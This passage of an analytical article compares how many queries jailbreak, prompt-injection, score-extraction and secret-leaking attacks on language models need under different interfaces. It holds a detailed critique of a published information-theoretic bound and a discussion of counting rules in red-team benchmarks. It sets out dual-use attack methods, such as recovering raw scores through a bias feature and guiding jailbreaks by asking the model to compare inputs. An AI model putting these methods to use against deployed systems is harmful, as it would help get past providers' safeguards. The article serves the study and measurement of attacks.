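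$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{0.01\cdot 0.99+0.02\cdot 0.98}{(0.02-0.01)^2} \approx 7.85 \cdot 295 \approx 2{,}300,$$

or about 4,600 replies in total.

Suppose that the interface returns log-probabilities and that the model complies exactly when its answer begins with "Sure". The log-probability of that token is −4.61 for the first prompt and −3.91 for the second, so one reply to each prompt is enough to show the difference of 0.69. If the compliance rates were 0.1% and 0.2%, the difference would still be 0.69, but telling the prompts apart by sampling would take about 23,500 replies per prompt.

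This comparison favours log-probabilities in several ways. A model can begin with "Sure" and then refuse, or comply without using the word, so the first token is only a rough guide to compliance. The token must also be among the few that the interface reports. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that only 23% of 710 working model endpoints on the platform OpenRouter returned log-probabilities, and those endpoints returned them for just the top 5 to 20 tokens. The values also varied between identical requests, partly because servers process many users' requests together. If this noise is large compared with 0.69, the attacker has to average several replies.

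Sampling also rests on the hidden assumption that the attacker can recognise compliance without error. With the error rates of the judge in *ATTCK-R*, the two prompts would appear to succeed 10.3% and 11.1% of the time, and the attacker would need about 26,000 replies to each prompt to tell them apart.

Few attackers, however, need the certainty of a statistical test. An attacker who keeps the prompt with more successes, and accepts being wrong one time in five, needs only about 210 replies per prompt. An attacker who wants a single harmful answer doesn't need to compare prompts, because even the weaker one produces a harmful answer after 100 replies on average. The 4,600 replies of the full test would contain about 69 harmful answers. A test that large is useful to someone who wants to measure the success rates, such as a developer comparing two safeguards or an attacker who wants a prompt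 that works reliably.

Chauvin and colleagues found a similar gap when they tried to detect small changes to a model rather than attack it. A test on log-probabilities needed about 20 tokens of output, while a test that compared sampled texts needed about 20,000 and still detected the changes less reliably.

### When the model compares two inputs

An attacker without log-probabilities can still ask the model about its own judgement. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, measured how much such answers reveal. They used Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that accepts images, because they could check its answers against its raw internal scores. As an attack gradually altered a picture, they asked the model at each step how confident it was, from 1 to 100, that the picture showed a particular object. Nearly all the answers were 0, 5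 or 95. The internal score changed from step to step while the stated number stayed the same, so the stated number gave an attacker almost no guidance.

Comparisons worked much better. When the model had to choose which of two versions was less likely to show the object, its choices mostly agreed with the hidden scores. It wrongly preferred the new version only when the scores were close, so accepting its answer did little harm. It more often missed a real improvement, which slows an attack but doesn't misdirect it.

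An attacker who sees only text can therefore get information much like a score. Each comparison gives the direction of a change but not its size, like the signs that label-only attackers collect from image classifiers. The attacker doesn't need to find the decision boundary first, as label-only attackers do, but the model's answer can be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues then tested both attacks guided by comparisons and those guided by log-probabilities. Their tests included prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model processes. The table gives success rates for the models on which they could try both kinds of attack.

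| Task and model | Before the attack | Guided by comparisons | Guided by log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread image, GPT-4o mini | 0% | 50.8% | 87.7% |
| Misread image, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0% | 47.4% | 82.5% |
| Misread image, Llama-3.2-90B | 0% | 28.1% | 10.5% |
| Prompt injection, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 75.0% | 76.8% |
| Jailbreak, GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 98% | 56% |

Comparisons recovered more than half of the benefit of log-probabilities on two of the image models and nearly all of it for prompt injection. In two rows, comparisons did better than log-probabilities, probably because the log-probability attack used its extra information poorly, as did the top-score attack on image classifiers that did worse than one using only labels. For the jailbreak, Zhang and colleagues suggest that pushing the model towards an opening such as "Sure" triggered its defences.

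The signal also depends on the model. The smallest Qwen model always chose the first picture, even when the researchers swapped the order, and GPT-4o mini refused to compare prompts in the jailbreak tests. Within the Qwen family, the success rate of the attack on images rose with model size, from 5.3% to 47.4%. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so the results don't show how readily the models of late 2026 answer such questions.

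These comparisons complicate the count because many of the queries are questions about candidate inputs, not attempts to use them. These queries still belong in the total because the target model answers them and the attack depends on its answers.

### Reasoning, length and the meaning of "text-only"

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the interface may show all of it, a summary or nothing. Reasoning can reveal which rule the model considered or how close it came to complying, even when the final answer is a stock refusal. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) therefore treats answers alone, with reasoning, with token scores and with both as four separate cases, and finds that attackers who adapt to the replies need fewer queries when they see more. The phrase "text-only" covers two of these cases, answers alone and answers with reasoning, because both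 return only text.

The length of a reply also matters. The first few words are often enough to recognise a refusal, but a judge that checks whether an answer is complete needs all of it. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier tests in which measured success fell as the target model produced more tokens, and suggest that judges may make different errors on long and short replies. Two studies with different length limits could therefore report different success rates for the same prompts and model. An attacker can also use length as a crude signal, because a long reply after a series of short refusals suggests that something has changed, although it may only be a longer refusal. If a provider charges for hidden reasoning by the token, the attacker can work out its length from the bill.

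Attackers who see the same text may also be able to use it in different ways. Zhang, Ding and colleagues assume an attacker who has no second model but can ask the target to compare inputs. Zhang, Wei and colleagues also assume that the attacker sees only text, but the attacks they study use a separate judge. An attacker could not get comparisons from a shop's assistant that answers only questions about orders, but a separate judge could still grade its replies. A query count from one of these settings therefore does not apply to the other, even though both studies could describe the interface as text-only.

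## Can every kind of reply be measured in bits?

An attacker can learn something new from a score, a label or a text, and information theory measures all three in the same unit, bits. If every reply carried a known number of useful bits, we could calculate by division how many queries to one interface equal one query to another, without running an attack on each. This works when the attacker wants to learn a hidden value, but much less well when the attacker wants an input that fools a classifier or gets past a refusal.

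### Bits and mutual information

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking out one of eight equally likely possibilities takes three such questions, because each answer halves the number that remain. In general, $K$ equally likely possibilities contain $\log_2 K$ bits. If some possibilities are likelier than others, the average is lower. The general formula, called the entropy of $T$, is

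$$H(T)=\sum_t p(t)\log_2\frac{1}{p(t)}.$$

A filter's reply gives an attacker one bit if the filter flags half of their inputs, but only 0.08 bits on average if it flags one in a hundred, because the attacker can nearly always predict the reply.

The attacker cares about some property $T$ of the model and sees a reply $Z$. The mutual information between them is the average amount by which the reply reduces the attacker's uncertainty about $T$:

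$$I(Z;T)=H(T)-H(T\mid Z).$$

A reply with $K$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits about anything, and no number of replies can carry more bits about $T$ than $T$ contains. A label from 1,000 classes therefore carries at most 9.97 bits, and a text of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 1,660. But an attacker who only wants to know whether the classifier still labels an image as a tabby gets at most one bit from the label, and a stock refusal that the attacker expected carries almost no information, however long it is.

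The capacity of an interface is the largest mutual information per reply that any choice of inputs can achieve. A flag that is always right has a capacity of one bit. If the flag is wrong 10% of the time at random, its capacity falls to 0.53 bits. An attacker may get far less than the capacity. For example, a label that could carry ten bits carries none when every small change to the cat photograph returns "tabby".

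Measuring replies in bits puts full scores, top-k scores and labels in the same order as counting queries does, because discarding part of a reply can't add information. The hope is that measuring in bits also shows how far apart the three are.

### Recovering a model's raw scores

They do show it for an attacker who wants to know fixed numbers inside a model. A language model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered complete lists of raw scores through OpenAI's interface. With slightly more lists than the model's internal width (2,048 for one older OpenAI model), they could work out that width. They could also recover the weights of the model's last layer, up to an ambiguity that no attacker can remove.

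The interface let users add a bias to the raw scores of up to 300 chosen tokens, a feature that developers use to steer a model's wording. Suppose that it returns only the token that scores highest after the bias. Each reply then names one of about 300 tokens, which is at most $\log_2 300\approx 8.2$ bits. Suppose also that the raw scores, measured from the highest one, are spread evenly between −100 and 0, and that the attacker wants each to $b$ binary digits after the point. A score then contains $\log_2 100 + b$ bits, and the attacker needs at least

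$$\frac{6.6+b}{8.2}$$

queries per score. This comes to about 1.5 queries for 6 bits of precision and 3.6 for 23 bits. The argument only counts possible replies, so under these assumptions it applies to every method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

Carlini and colleagues tested six methods. The number of queries per score can be below one because a single reply can reveal several scores.

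| What the interface returns | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five tokens with log-probabilities | Four tokens compared with a fifth | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top five tokens with log-probabilities | All five used at once | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Top token with its log-probability | Small shifts in that value | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Top token only | Binary search, one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
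| Top token only | Many tokens at once | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Top token only | Many tokens at once, with balanced odds | 18.0 | 3.7 |

The last three methods receive the same kind of reply but extract different amounts of information from it. In the binary search, the reply is either the token under test or the model's usual top token, so it carries at most one bit. The best method sets the biases so that many tokens are about equally likely to rank first, which brings the information in each reply much closer to the maximum of 8.2 bits. It needed 3.7 queries per score for 18 bits of precision, compared with the formula's minimum of about 3.0.

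This makes it possible to calculate an exchange rate. At 23 bits of precision, an attacker who sees the top five log-probabilities needs 0.25 queries per score, while an attacker who sees only the top token needs at least 3.6. One query with log-probabilities is therefore worth at least 14 without them. The 3.6 is a minimum, unlike the larger numbers in the rates for image classifiers, so a better top-token attack can't bring the rate below 14. A better attack using log-probabilities could only raise it.

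The calculation assumes that scores are spread evenly and independently, which Carlini and colleagues call its main unrealistic feature. Real scores probably cluster. An attacker who knew how they cluster would have less to learn, so the true minimum may be lower.

More information per reply helps only if the attacker can use it. In theory, the method that uses all five log-probabilities needs 0.2 queries per score, fewer than the method that sets one aside as a reference. In practice, it needed 0.64 and recovered half as many bits, because small rounding errors grew in the calculation and the attacker had to repeat some queries.

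After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the log-probabilities it reports. Google also changed its interface to block the attack or make it more expensive. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an attacker who can't combine bias with log-probabilities needs about 370,000 queries to get one complete list, up from about 25,000, and the list is slightly less precise.

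Bits work equally well for measuring replies that leak a secret the model can read, such as a password in a company's files. Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, estimate that an attacker needs about $H(S)/b$ prompts to learn a secret $S$ with entropy $H(S)$ when each answer leaks $b$ bits. In their simulation, about $n$ well-chosen yes-or-no questions recovered an $n$-bit key more than 99% of the time.

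### A general formula for language models

Kaneko and Baldwin propose to price attacks on language models in general this way. Their target property $T$ can be a secret text or simply whether an attack succeeds. If $I$ is the mutual information between one reply and $T$, and $\varepsilon$ is the chance of failure that the attacker will accept, they claim that every attack needs at least

$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

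queries. Doubling the bits per reply would then halve the minimum number of queries, and a provider could calculate the effect of showing scores or reasoning before any attacker tried it.

The researchers tested the formula on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The attacker tried to jailbreak the model, extract its system prompt (the hidden instructions that a developer gives it), or recover articles that the researchers had made it unlearn. The attacker could send at most 2,000 queries and saw text alone, text with scores, text with the model's reasoning, or all three.

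In the main results, attacks needed about a thousand queries with text alone, about a hundred with scores added and a few dozen with visible reasoning. Kaneko and Baldwin also plotted the number of queries against the estimated bits per reply on logarithmic scales, where an inverse relation is a line with a slope of −1. For adaptive attacks, which use earlier replies to choose the next query, the average slopes for the seven models ranged from −0.97 to −1.03. For fixed attacks, which only paraphrased a starting prompt until a version worked, they ranged from −0.32 to 0.26.

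MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the university where Kaneko and Baldwin work, presents the formula as a way to measure attacks and set rate limits. In *SPORE*, Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026) use it to assess an attack that extracts private data from an assistant's memory.

### One query where the formula demands ten

A simple case shows that the formula is wrong. Suppose a provider has switched on a new filter for a random half of its customers, and one harmless test input is flagged exactly when the filter is on. An attacker can find out whether the filter is on for a given account, with no chance of error, by sending that input once. The reply carries one bit, so $I=1$. Yet the formula requires $\log_2 1000\approx 9.97$, or ten queries, for an error probability of at most one in a thousand, and twenty for one in a million.

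The formula also requires the replies to carry more information about $T$ than $T$ contains. They must carry at least $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits in total, which is ten here, but a yes-or-no property contains at most one. A provider who relied on the formula and allowed each account nine queries would believe an attacker still had more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, even though the attacker had been certain since the first reply.

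The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result that connects the chance of guessing a hidden value wrongly with the uncertainty that remains about it. Write $h(\varepsilon)$ for the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $\varepsilon$. An attacker who guesses a yes-or-no property wrongly with probability at most $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is below one half, can have at most $h(\varepsilon)$ bits of uncertainty left. Since $N$ replies remove at most $N\cdot I$ bits, where $I$ is now the most that any single query can reveal,

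$$N\cdot I \ \ge\ H(T)-h(\varepsilon).$$

This much is correct. The proof then observes, also correctly, that $h(\varepsilon)$ is less than $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, and concludes that $N\cdot I\ge\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. That doesn't follow. Putting the larger quantity in place of $h(\varepsilon)$ gives

$$N\cdot I \ \ge\ H(T)-\log_2(1/\varepsilon),$$

where the logarithm still has its minus sign. In the filter example the right-hand side is $1-9.97=-8.97$, which rules out nothing. The version that Kaneko and Baldwin published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, contains the same step.

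What Fano's inequality does imply for a yes-or-no property is

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{H(T)-h(\varepsilon)}{I}.$$

With $H(T)=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the numerator is 0.989, so the minimum is one query, as it should be. Reducing $\varepsilon$ raises the numerator towards 1 but never above it.

For a hidden value with $K$ equally likely possibilities, Kaneko and Baldwin derive a correct bound,

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K-1}{I},$$

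and then simplify it to the same $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$ when $K$ is large. That is legitimate, because it replaces the numerator with something smaller, but it throws away nearly all of the bound. For a random 128-bit key and one bit per reply, the full version gives a minimum of 127 queries, and the simplified one gives ten. The formula thus demands ten queries for a fact that takes one and also for a key that takes about 127. The size of the secret determines the cost in both cases, and the formula leaves it out.

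### Where the logarithm belongs

The term $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ does appear when replies are noisy and the attacker repeats a test to become more certain. Suppose the flag in the filter example is wrong 10% of the time, with fresh noise on every reply. If the attacker sends the same input nine times and takes the majority answer, that answer is wrong with probability 0.0009. By the formula, that error rate would require 19 queries, because each reply carries only 0.53 bits, so the formula fails here too.

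Repeated replies also overlap in what they reveal. The first noisy flag gives 0.53 bits about the filter, and the second adds only 0.21. The total can't exceed one bit however long the attacker continues. Kaneko and Baldwin multiply the information from one reply by $N$, which gives a valid upper bound on the total, but in some equations they wrongly equate this bound with the total itself. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, in *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics*, study how such totals behave as the number of noisy replies an observer collects grows.

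An attacker can do better than nine queries on average by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The relevant quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D$, which measures how strongly an average reply favours the true hypothesis over the false one. If the filter is on, a flag is nine times as likely as it would be if the filter were off, and a missing flag is one ninth as likely. The average evidence per reply, in bits, is therefore

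$$D = 0.9\log_2 9+0.1\log_2\tfrac19 \approx 2.54.$$

The statistician Abraham Wald showed in the 1940s that such a test needs about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/D$ replies on average, which is 3.9 here. Because the evidence arrives in whole steps, the attacker has to wait until one answer leads the other by four, which takes about five replies.

Kaneko and Baldwin use Wald's test to argue that their minimum is achievable, treating $D$ and $I$ as interchangeable. They state in the main text that the two differ by a factor between one and two, and in the appendix they give $I$ the definition of $D$. But with the noisy flag, $D$ and $I$ differ by a factor of almost five. With the noiseless flag, $I$ is one bit and $D$ is infinite, because a single reply rules out the wrong answer completely.

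The formula has roughly the right shape when an attacker collects very faint hints about one hidden yes-or-no fact. If each reply is almost pure noise, as with a flag that is right 51% of the time, $D$ is about four times $I$. The average number of queries is then inversely proportional to the mutual information, as in the formula, but is only about a quarter of the number the formula gives.

### What the measurements show

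The query counts don't depend on the theorem. In these attacks, one reply with scores replaced about ten text-only replies, and one with visible reasoning replaced perhaps thirty. According to the paper's conclusion, scores or reasoning cut the median jailbreak from thousands of queries to tens, but the results section gives a reduction of roughly tenfold for both together.

As with the image classifiers in 2018, part of the gap comes from the attack's design. One of the two adaptive attacks chooses words by how likely they make the model to begin its reply by accepting rather than refusing. It reads these likelihoods directly when the interface returns scores, but has to estimate them by sampling when the interface returns only text. The 2,000-query limit makes the gap look smaller, because an attack that would have needed 5,000 queries with text alone can't appear in the results with its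 true number of queries. For GPT-4o mini and the OLMo models, "visible reasoning" is text that the model wrote because the prompt told it to think step by step, so an attacker could get it through an interface that returns only text.

The slopes are harder to interpret. A slope of −1 supports an inverse relation between queries and estimated bits, but it doesn't test the factor $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, which is the incorrect part of the theorem. The flat slopes for the fixed attacks follow largely from the set-up. These attacks ignore scores, so adding scores to the reply raised the estimated information without changing the number of queries.

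The number of bits per reply is an estimate. Kaneko and Baldwin trained a network to tell real pairs of reply and success label from mismatched ones. The network was RoBERTa, an older and fairly small language model, with its weights fixed and a few layers added. The better it separates the pairs, the higher the estimate. They trained it with three objectives and kept the highest result. In theory, each method gives a value no higher than the true mutual information, $I$, and they describe the choice as conservative. For a claimed minimum number of queries it is the opposite, because underestimating $I$ makes $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$ too high. They also acknowledge that the estimates are approximations.

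More basically, it is unclear what the estimates measure. For jailbreaks, the success label comes from running OpenAI's moderation classifier on the model's reply. If the label applies to the same reply that the attacker sees, the text alone determines it, so adding scores can't raise the true mutual information. Yet Kaneko and Baldwin report that scores or reasoning add about half a bit per query. Either the extra signals made the label easier for the network to predict, or the label applies to something else, such as the outcome of the whole attack.

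If it does describe the same reply, something like the inverse relation would appear even without any learning, because the mutual information would equal the entropy of the success label, which depends only on how often the attack succeeds. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time needs 100 replies on average and has a label entropy of 0.08 bits. At a success rate of 10%, it needs ten replies and has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Queries fall tenfold while bits rise almost sixfold, which is a slope of about −1.3 on logarithmic scales. The measured slopes are closer to −1, so this probably isn't the full explanation, but a falling line alone is still weak evidence that attackers were using leaked information.

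The same doubt applies to Kaneko and Baldwin's experiment with randomness. When they made the models' output less varied, the estimated leakage fell and attacks needed more queries. They attribute the increase in queries to the lost information. But when output is less varied, a model that usually refuses also has fewer chances to produce a rare compliant answer, and that alone would make attacks longer.

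### Finding an input that works

Even a correct bound would be a poor fit for jailbreaks and attacks on classifiers, because all these formulas describe an attacker who wants to identify a hidden value. In those attacks, the attacker is searching for an input that works, and the search can take far more or far fewer queries than the number of bits involved.

Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 wordings gets past a model's refusals, and that each reply shows only whether the model refused. Identifying the right wording takes 9.97 bits, and a reply carries at most one bit, so the attacker needs at least ten queries. The actual average is about 500, because the attacker can try only one wording at a time. The first reply carries just 0.011 bits because it is almost certain to be a refusal. Ten queries would be enough only if each one could test half of the remaining wordings at once.

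Now suppose that each of the 1,000 wordings works with a probability of one half, independently of the others. A full description of which ones work contains 1,000 bits, but the attacker needs only two tries on average to find one that works and can stop without knowing anything about the untried wordings. In the extreme case, the attacker needs no information from the model, as when Square Attack's first query succeeds.

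Plain repetition of one prompt is also a search, and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ appears there as well. Rearranging the earlier formula for repeated replies, with a chance $p$ of compliance each time and a chance $\varepsilon$ of total failure, gives approximately

$$N\approx\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{p}.$$

At 1% compliance and $\varepsilon=0.001$, this is about 690 replies. The formula closely resembles the one Kaneko and Baldwin propose, but here the denominator is the chance of success. An attacker who only repeats a prompt does not use the information in the failed replies.

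For a search, the ratio of bits in two kinds of reply doesn't give the exchange rate between them. A list of 1,000 probabilities with six decimal places could carry up to about 20,000 bits, roughly 2,000 times as many as a label. The exchange rates for image classifiers were far lower, at 1.7 to 234, and a typical score attack uses only the gap between two classes' scores.

Research on simpler classifiers had already separated the task of evading a classifier from that of reconstructing its boundary. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) considers classifiers that divide all possible inputs into two sets, one of which is convex (it has no dents or holes). An attacker can find an input that evades such a classifier at close to the lowest possible cost, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. The attacker doesn't need to reconstruct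 the boundary, which is hard in general. Reconstruction is feasible when the boundary is flat, but even then the direct search in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) takes fewer queries than an earlier method based on reconstruction.

Other attacks do require the attacker to know the boundary, and for those, information sets a minimum number of queries. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) proves a lower bound on queries that rises with the entropy of the classifier's errors, meaning how unpredictable their location is to someone who doesn't know the training data. The attack in that proof has to push a sufficiently large share of all inputs, rather than one picture, into the region where the classifier is wrong. An attacker who knows little about where that region lies can't do this reliably.

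Bits are the most natural measure when the attacker's goal is knowledge itself. An attacker might ask a series of harmless-looking questions and assemble the answers into something the model would refuse to explain directly. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) contrasts this with jailbreaks, which either produce the forbidden output or don't. It measures harm by how much forbidden information the attacker gains, and describes a defence that limits this amount for a given number of queries by returning an empty reply at random. Bits are still difficult to measure in real conversations. *A False Sense of Safety* (2024), an earlier version of the same work, found mutual information too hard to estimate and instead had its automated attacker rate the relevance of what it had collected.

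## Do batched, repeated and adaptive requests count as one query or many?

A commercial interface can return a hundred replies to one message or need three messages to produce one reply, yet most comparisons of attacks take the number of queries as given. It helps to count three things separately. A request is one message sent to the provider. A target call is one independently generated reply from the model under attack, however the attacker asked for it. A round is a set of queries that the attacker can send at the same time because none depends on another's reply. The table applies these counts to invented cases.

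| What the attacker does | Requests | Target calls | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for 100 replies to one prompt | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Submits a batch job with 1,000 prompts | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Puts ten questions into one prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Holds a five-turn conversation and rewrites two of the prompts twice after refusals | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Gets two rate-limit errors, then a reply | 3 | 1 | 1 |
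| Sends one input 100 times to average out noise | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Starts a training job that reports losses on 1,000 examples | 1 | 0 | 1 |

### One request, many answers

An attacker who asks for 100 replies to one prompt in a single request gets 100 chances at a harmful answer, but counting requests gives a total of one. Counting replies gives 100, but that total would be the same if the attacker had sent 100 different prompts and received one reply to each. Repeating one prompt measures how often it works, while sending different prompts tries a wider range of attacks.

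A batch job is a file of prompts that the provider works through in its own time. According to Anthropic's *Batch processing*, one job can hold up to 100,000 prompts, each handled independently. Anthropic counts both messages and prompts. Its *Rate limits* describes one limit on messages per minute and another on prompts waiting in the queue, where every prompt in a job counts separately. A researcher who counted jobs could report a single query for an attack that received 100,000 replies. The number of replies doesn't show that the attacker had to write every prompt before seeing any answer. It also leaves out prompts that never reached the model because they were still waiting when the job expired, which can happen after 24 hours.

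When one prompt contains several questions, counting requests or replies understates how much information the attacker can get. Ten yes-or-no answers can carry up to ten bits, but they arrive in one reply to one request. Counting them as ten queries would overcount, because the model writes the answers one after another, so each can influence the next, and one objectionable question can make it refuse all ten. The fairest record is one target call, with the number of answers stated beside it.

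Training jobs are the most extreme case. Some providers let customers train a copy of a model on their own examples. Suppose such a service reports the loss on each example, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the desired answer. If the desired answer is "Sure" and its probability is 0.0004, the loss is 7.8. Raising the probability to 0.004 lowers the loss to 5.5. One job with 1,000 examples would return 1,000 such scores, even if the model's ordinary interface returned only text. The attacker would have made one request and received no generated reply, so each example with its own reported loss should count as a query. If the service reports only the average loss, the attacker gets a single number. Losses from late in the job are less useful, because they describe a model that training has already changed.

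Repeated requests count as separate queries, even when the attacker averages the replies into one measurement. An attacker who sends one picture 100 times to a service with noisy scores gets one usable number, but the service has answered 100 times. The label-only attack of 2018 used 50 noisy copies of every picture, so counting pictures would have given a total 50 times too low. However, the number of replies alone doesn't show that the attacker got only one number from every 50.

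### Conversations, retries and substitute models

The final transcript of a conversation can contain only a small part of what the attacker sent, because it omits exchanges the attacker discarded by rewriting a refused prompt, going back to an earlier turn or starting again. Zhang and colleagues therefore set separate limits on turns and "interactions" in their benchmark of multi-turn attacks. An interaction is one exchange with the target, whether or not the attacker keeps it.

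X-Teaming and Crescendo were each tested twice, first with their original settings and up to 50 interactions, then with at most ten interactions, no restarts and at most three retries per turn. X-Teaming can restart with a new strategy when a conversation fails, while Crescendo keeps to one strategy. Against GPT-4o, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 87.9% to 71.7% in the second test, while Crescendo's rose from 74.2% to 79.3%. Their order also reversed on two Llama models, but not on GPT-5. Both attacks used the same kind of judge, so different standards of success don't explain the reversal. But the second test changed several settings at once, so the number of interactions may account for only part of it.

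Even a full count of interactions doesn't measure how long each one is. Later turns have longer inputs because the model has to process the whole conversation so far before each reply.

Automatic retries add requests that the attacker may not notice. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*, its software libraries resend some requests after a rate-limit error, and failed requests count towards the customer's limits per minute. The attacker's program may therefore record one call when the provider received three requests. Counting replies would also give one, which measures what the attacker learned but not the traffic the provider could observe.

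A retry can change which model answers. Several Claude models have safety classifiers that can decline a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that a developer can name up to three substitute models to retry a declined request, so one request can involve attempts by four models. The response names the model that answered and lists every attempt. For about an hour afterwards, turns in the same conversation may go straight to the substitute.

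When a target model declines a request and a substitute answers it, the target's record should show one failed call. If a classifier steps in halfway through a streamed reply, one model can begin the text and another continue it. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, the institute's testing tool, Inspect, records which model served each reply. A tester who ignored these records could credit a jailbreak to a model that had refused, or count queries that the target never received.

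### The same number of replies for every attack

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that settles most of these cases. Every reply the target generates independently counts as one target call, including replies that arrive together in a batch. Refusals, blocked replies and warm-up calls count too. Calls to the attacker's own models and to judges go into separate totals. An attack stops at its first success, and a goal it never achieves counts as having used the full budget.

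Papers differ in which calls they count and which goals they average over. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports calls per successful jailbreak, counting calls to the target and to any attacker model but not to the judges. Its new attack averages 7.9 calls by that rule, which can't be compared directly with an average of target calls alone over all goals.

He and colleagues tested 11 attacks with a budget of up to 100 target calls per goal. One of them, TAP, uses earlier replies to decide which prompts to develop. Another, Best-of-N, repeatedly tries random variations of a prompt. Both were run on 200 harmful goals against the open model Llama 3.1 8B. After 5 calls per goal, TAP had succeeded on 60.5% of the goals and Best-of-N on 43.5%. After 100 calls, TAP had succeeded on 91.5% and Best-of-N on 96.0%. A paper that reported only one of these budgets would mislead readers about which attack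 does better at the other.

The leading method also changed in the average over five models on a second set of 100 goals. The table includes PAIR, another guided search, which revises a single prompt after each reply.

| Target calls per goal | TAP | Best-of-N | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 45.2% | 38.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
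| 50 | 65.4% | 68.8% | 47.8% |
| 100 | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

These figures also show why replies in a batch have to count separately. Best-of-N and PAIR are almost level after ten target calls, but the researchers ran Best-of-N in batches of ten, while PAIR needed each reply before writing its next prompt. If a batch counted as one query, ten queries would mean 100 replies for Best-of-N and only ten for PAIR, and the comparison would be 78.6% for Best-of-N against 36.8% for PAIR.

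The reversal between TAP and Best-of-N doesn't hold for every model. Against GPT-4o, TAP led after 100 calls, by 85.0% to 54.5% on the first set of goals. In another test, with a different judge and three newer commercial models, TAP averaged 35.0% after 20 calls and Best-of-N averaged 7.0%. Best-of-N's lead on Llama 3.1 8B was nine goals out of 200. Judge errors could account for part of that lead, since false alarms add up over repeated attempts and Best-of-N gave its judge more replies to assess.

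An attack with a higher success rate can also need more calls per success. On that model, Best-of-N used an average of 27.4 calls per goal and TAP used 16.2, with every failure counted as 100 calls. Dividing by the success rates gives 28.5 calls per success for Best-of-N and 17.7 for TAP. An attacker would choose Best-of-N to achieve as many goals as possible and TAP to use fewer calls per success.

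He and colleagues acknowledge that counting target calls doesn't measure the number of tokens, the price or the work of writing prompts by hand. Their rule doesn't yet cover conversations. The simplest extension is to count every reply the target gives in a conversation, including those the attacker discards.

### Which queries count when people do the testing

With human testers, it can be unclear which queries are part of an attack. Anthropic offered rewards to outside testers for jailbreaks that got past its Constitutional Classifiers, which check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some participants might have used their access for other purposes, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts only queries from participants whose refusal rate exceeds 5%.

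The rule counts either all of a participant's queries or none of them. A participant with 60 refusals in 1,000 queries adds all 1,000 to the total, even if many had nothing to do with testing, while one with 40 refusals adds none. The rule could therefore leave out a careful attacker who rarely triggers the classifiers. It also makes the total depend on the defence. If a new system refuses less often, fewer participants pass the 5% threshold, even if they behave as before.

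This matters because Cunningham and colleagues get their main result by dividing the number of high-risk vulnerabilities by the total. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as that of a model without safeguards.

| System | Counted queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
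| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single discovery. The final system and the system with one classifier had three discoveries between them. If the two were equally robust, chance alone would give the final system a result at least this favourable about 55% of the time. The same calculation comparing the final system with the previous generation gives about 15%.

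The usefulness of a query also varied between systems. For the last two, testers could submit queries without using up credits, and they received sample questions with the grading criteria. Free access may have encouraged them to try weaker ideas, which would lower the number of discoveries per query, while the samples probably made their attempts more effective. Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the eight questions.

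The two middle systems have almost the same rate per thousand queries, but testers took less time on average to find vulnerabilities in the one with two classifiers. Testers of the final system sent their 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or one every 32 seconds. At that pace some of them probably used scripts, so the number of queries is a poor measure of how much human effort the system withstood.

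### Ten queries or 999

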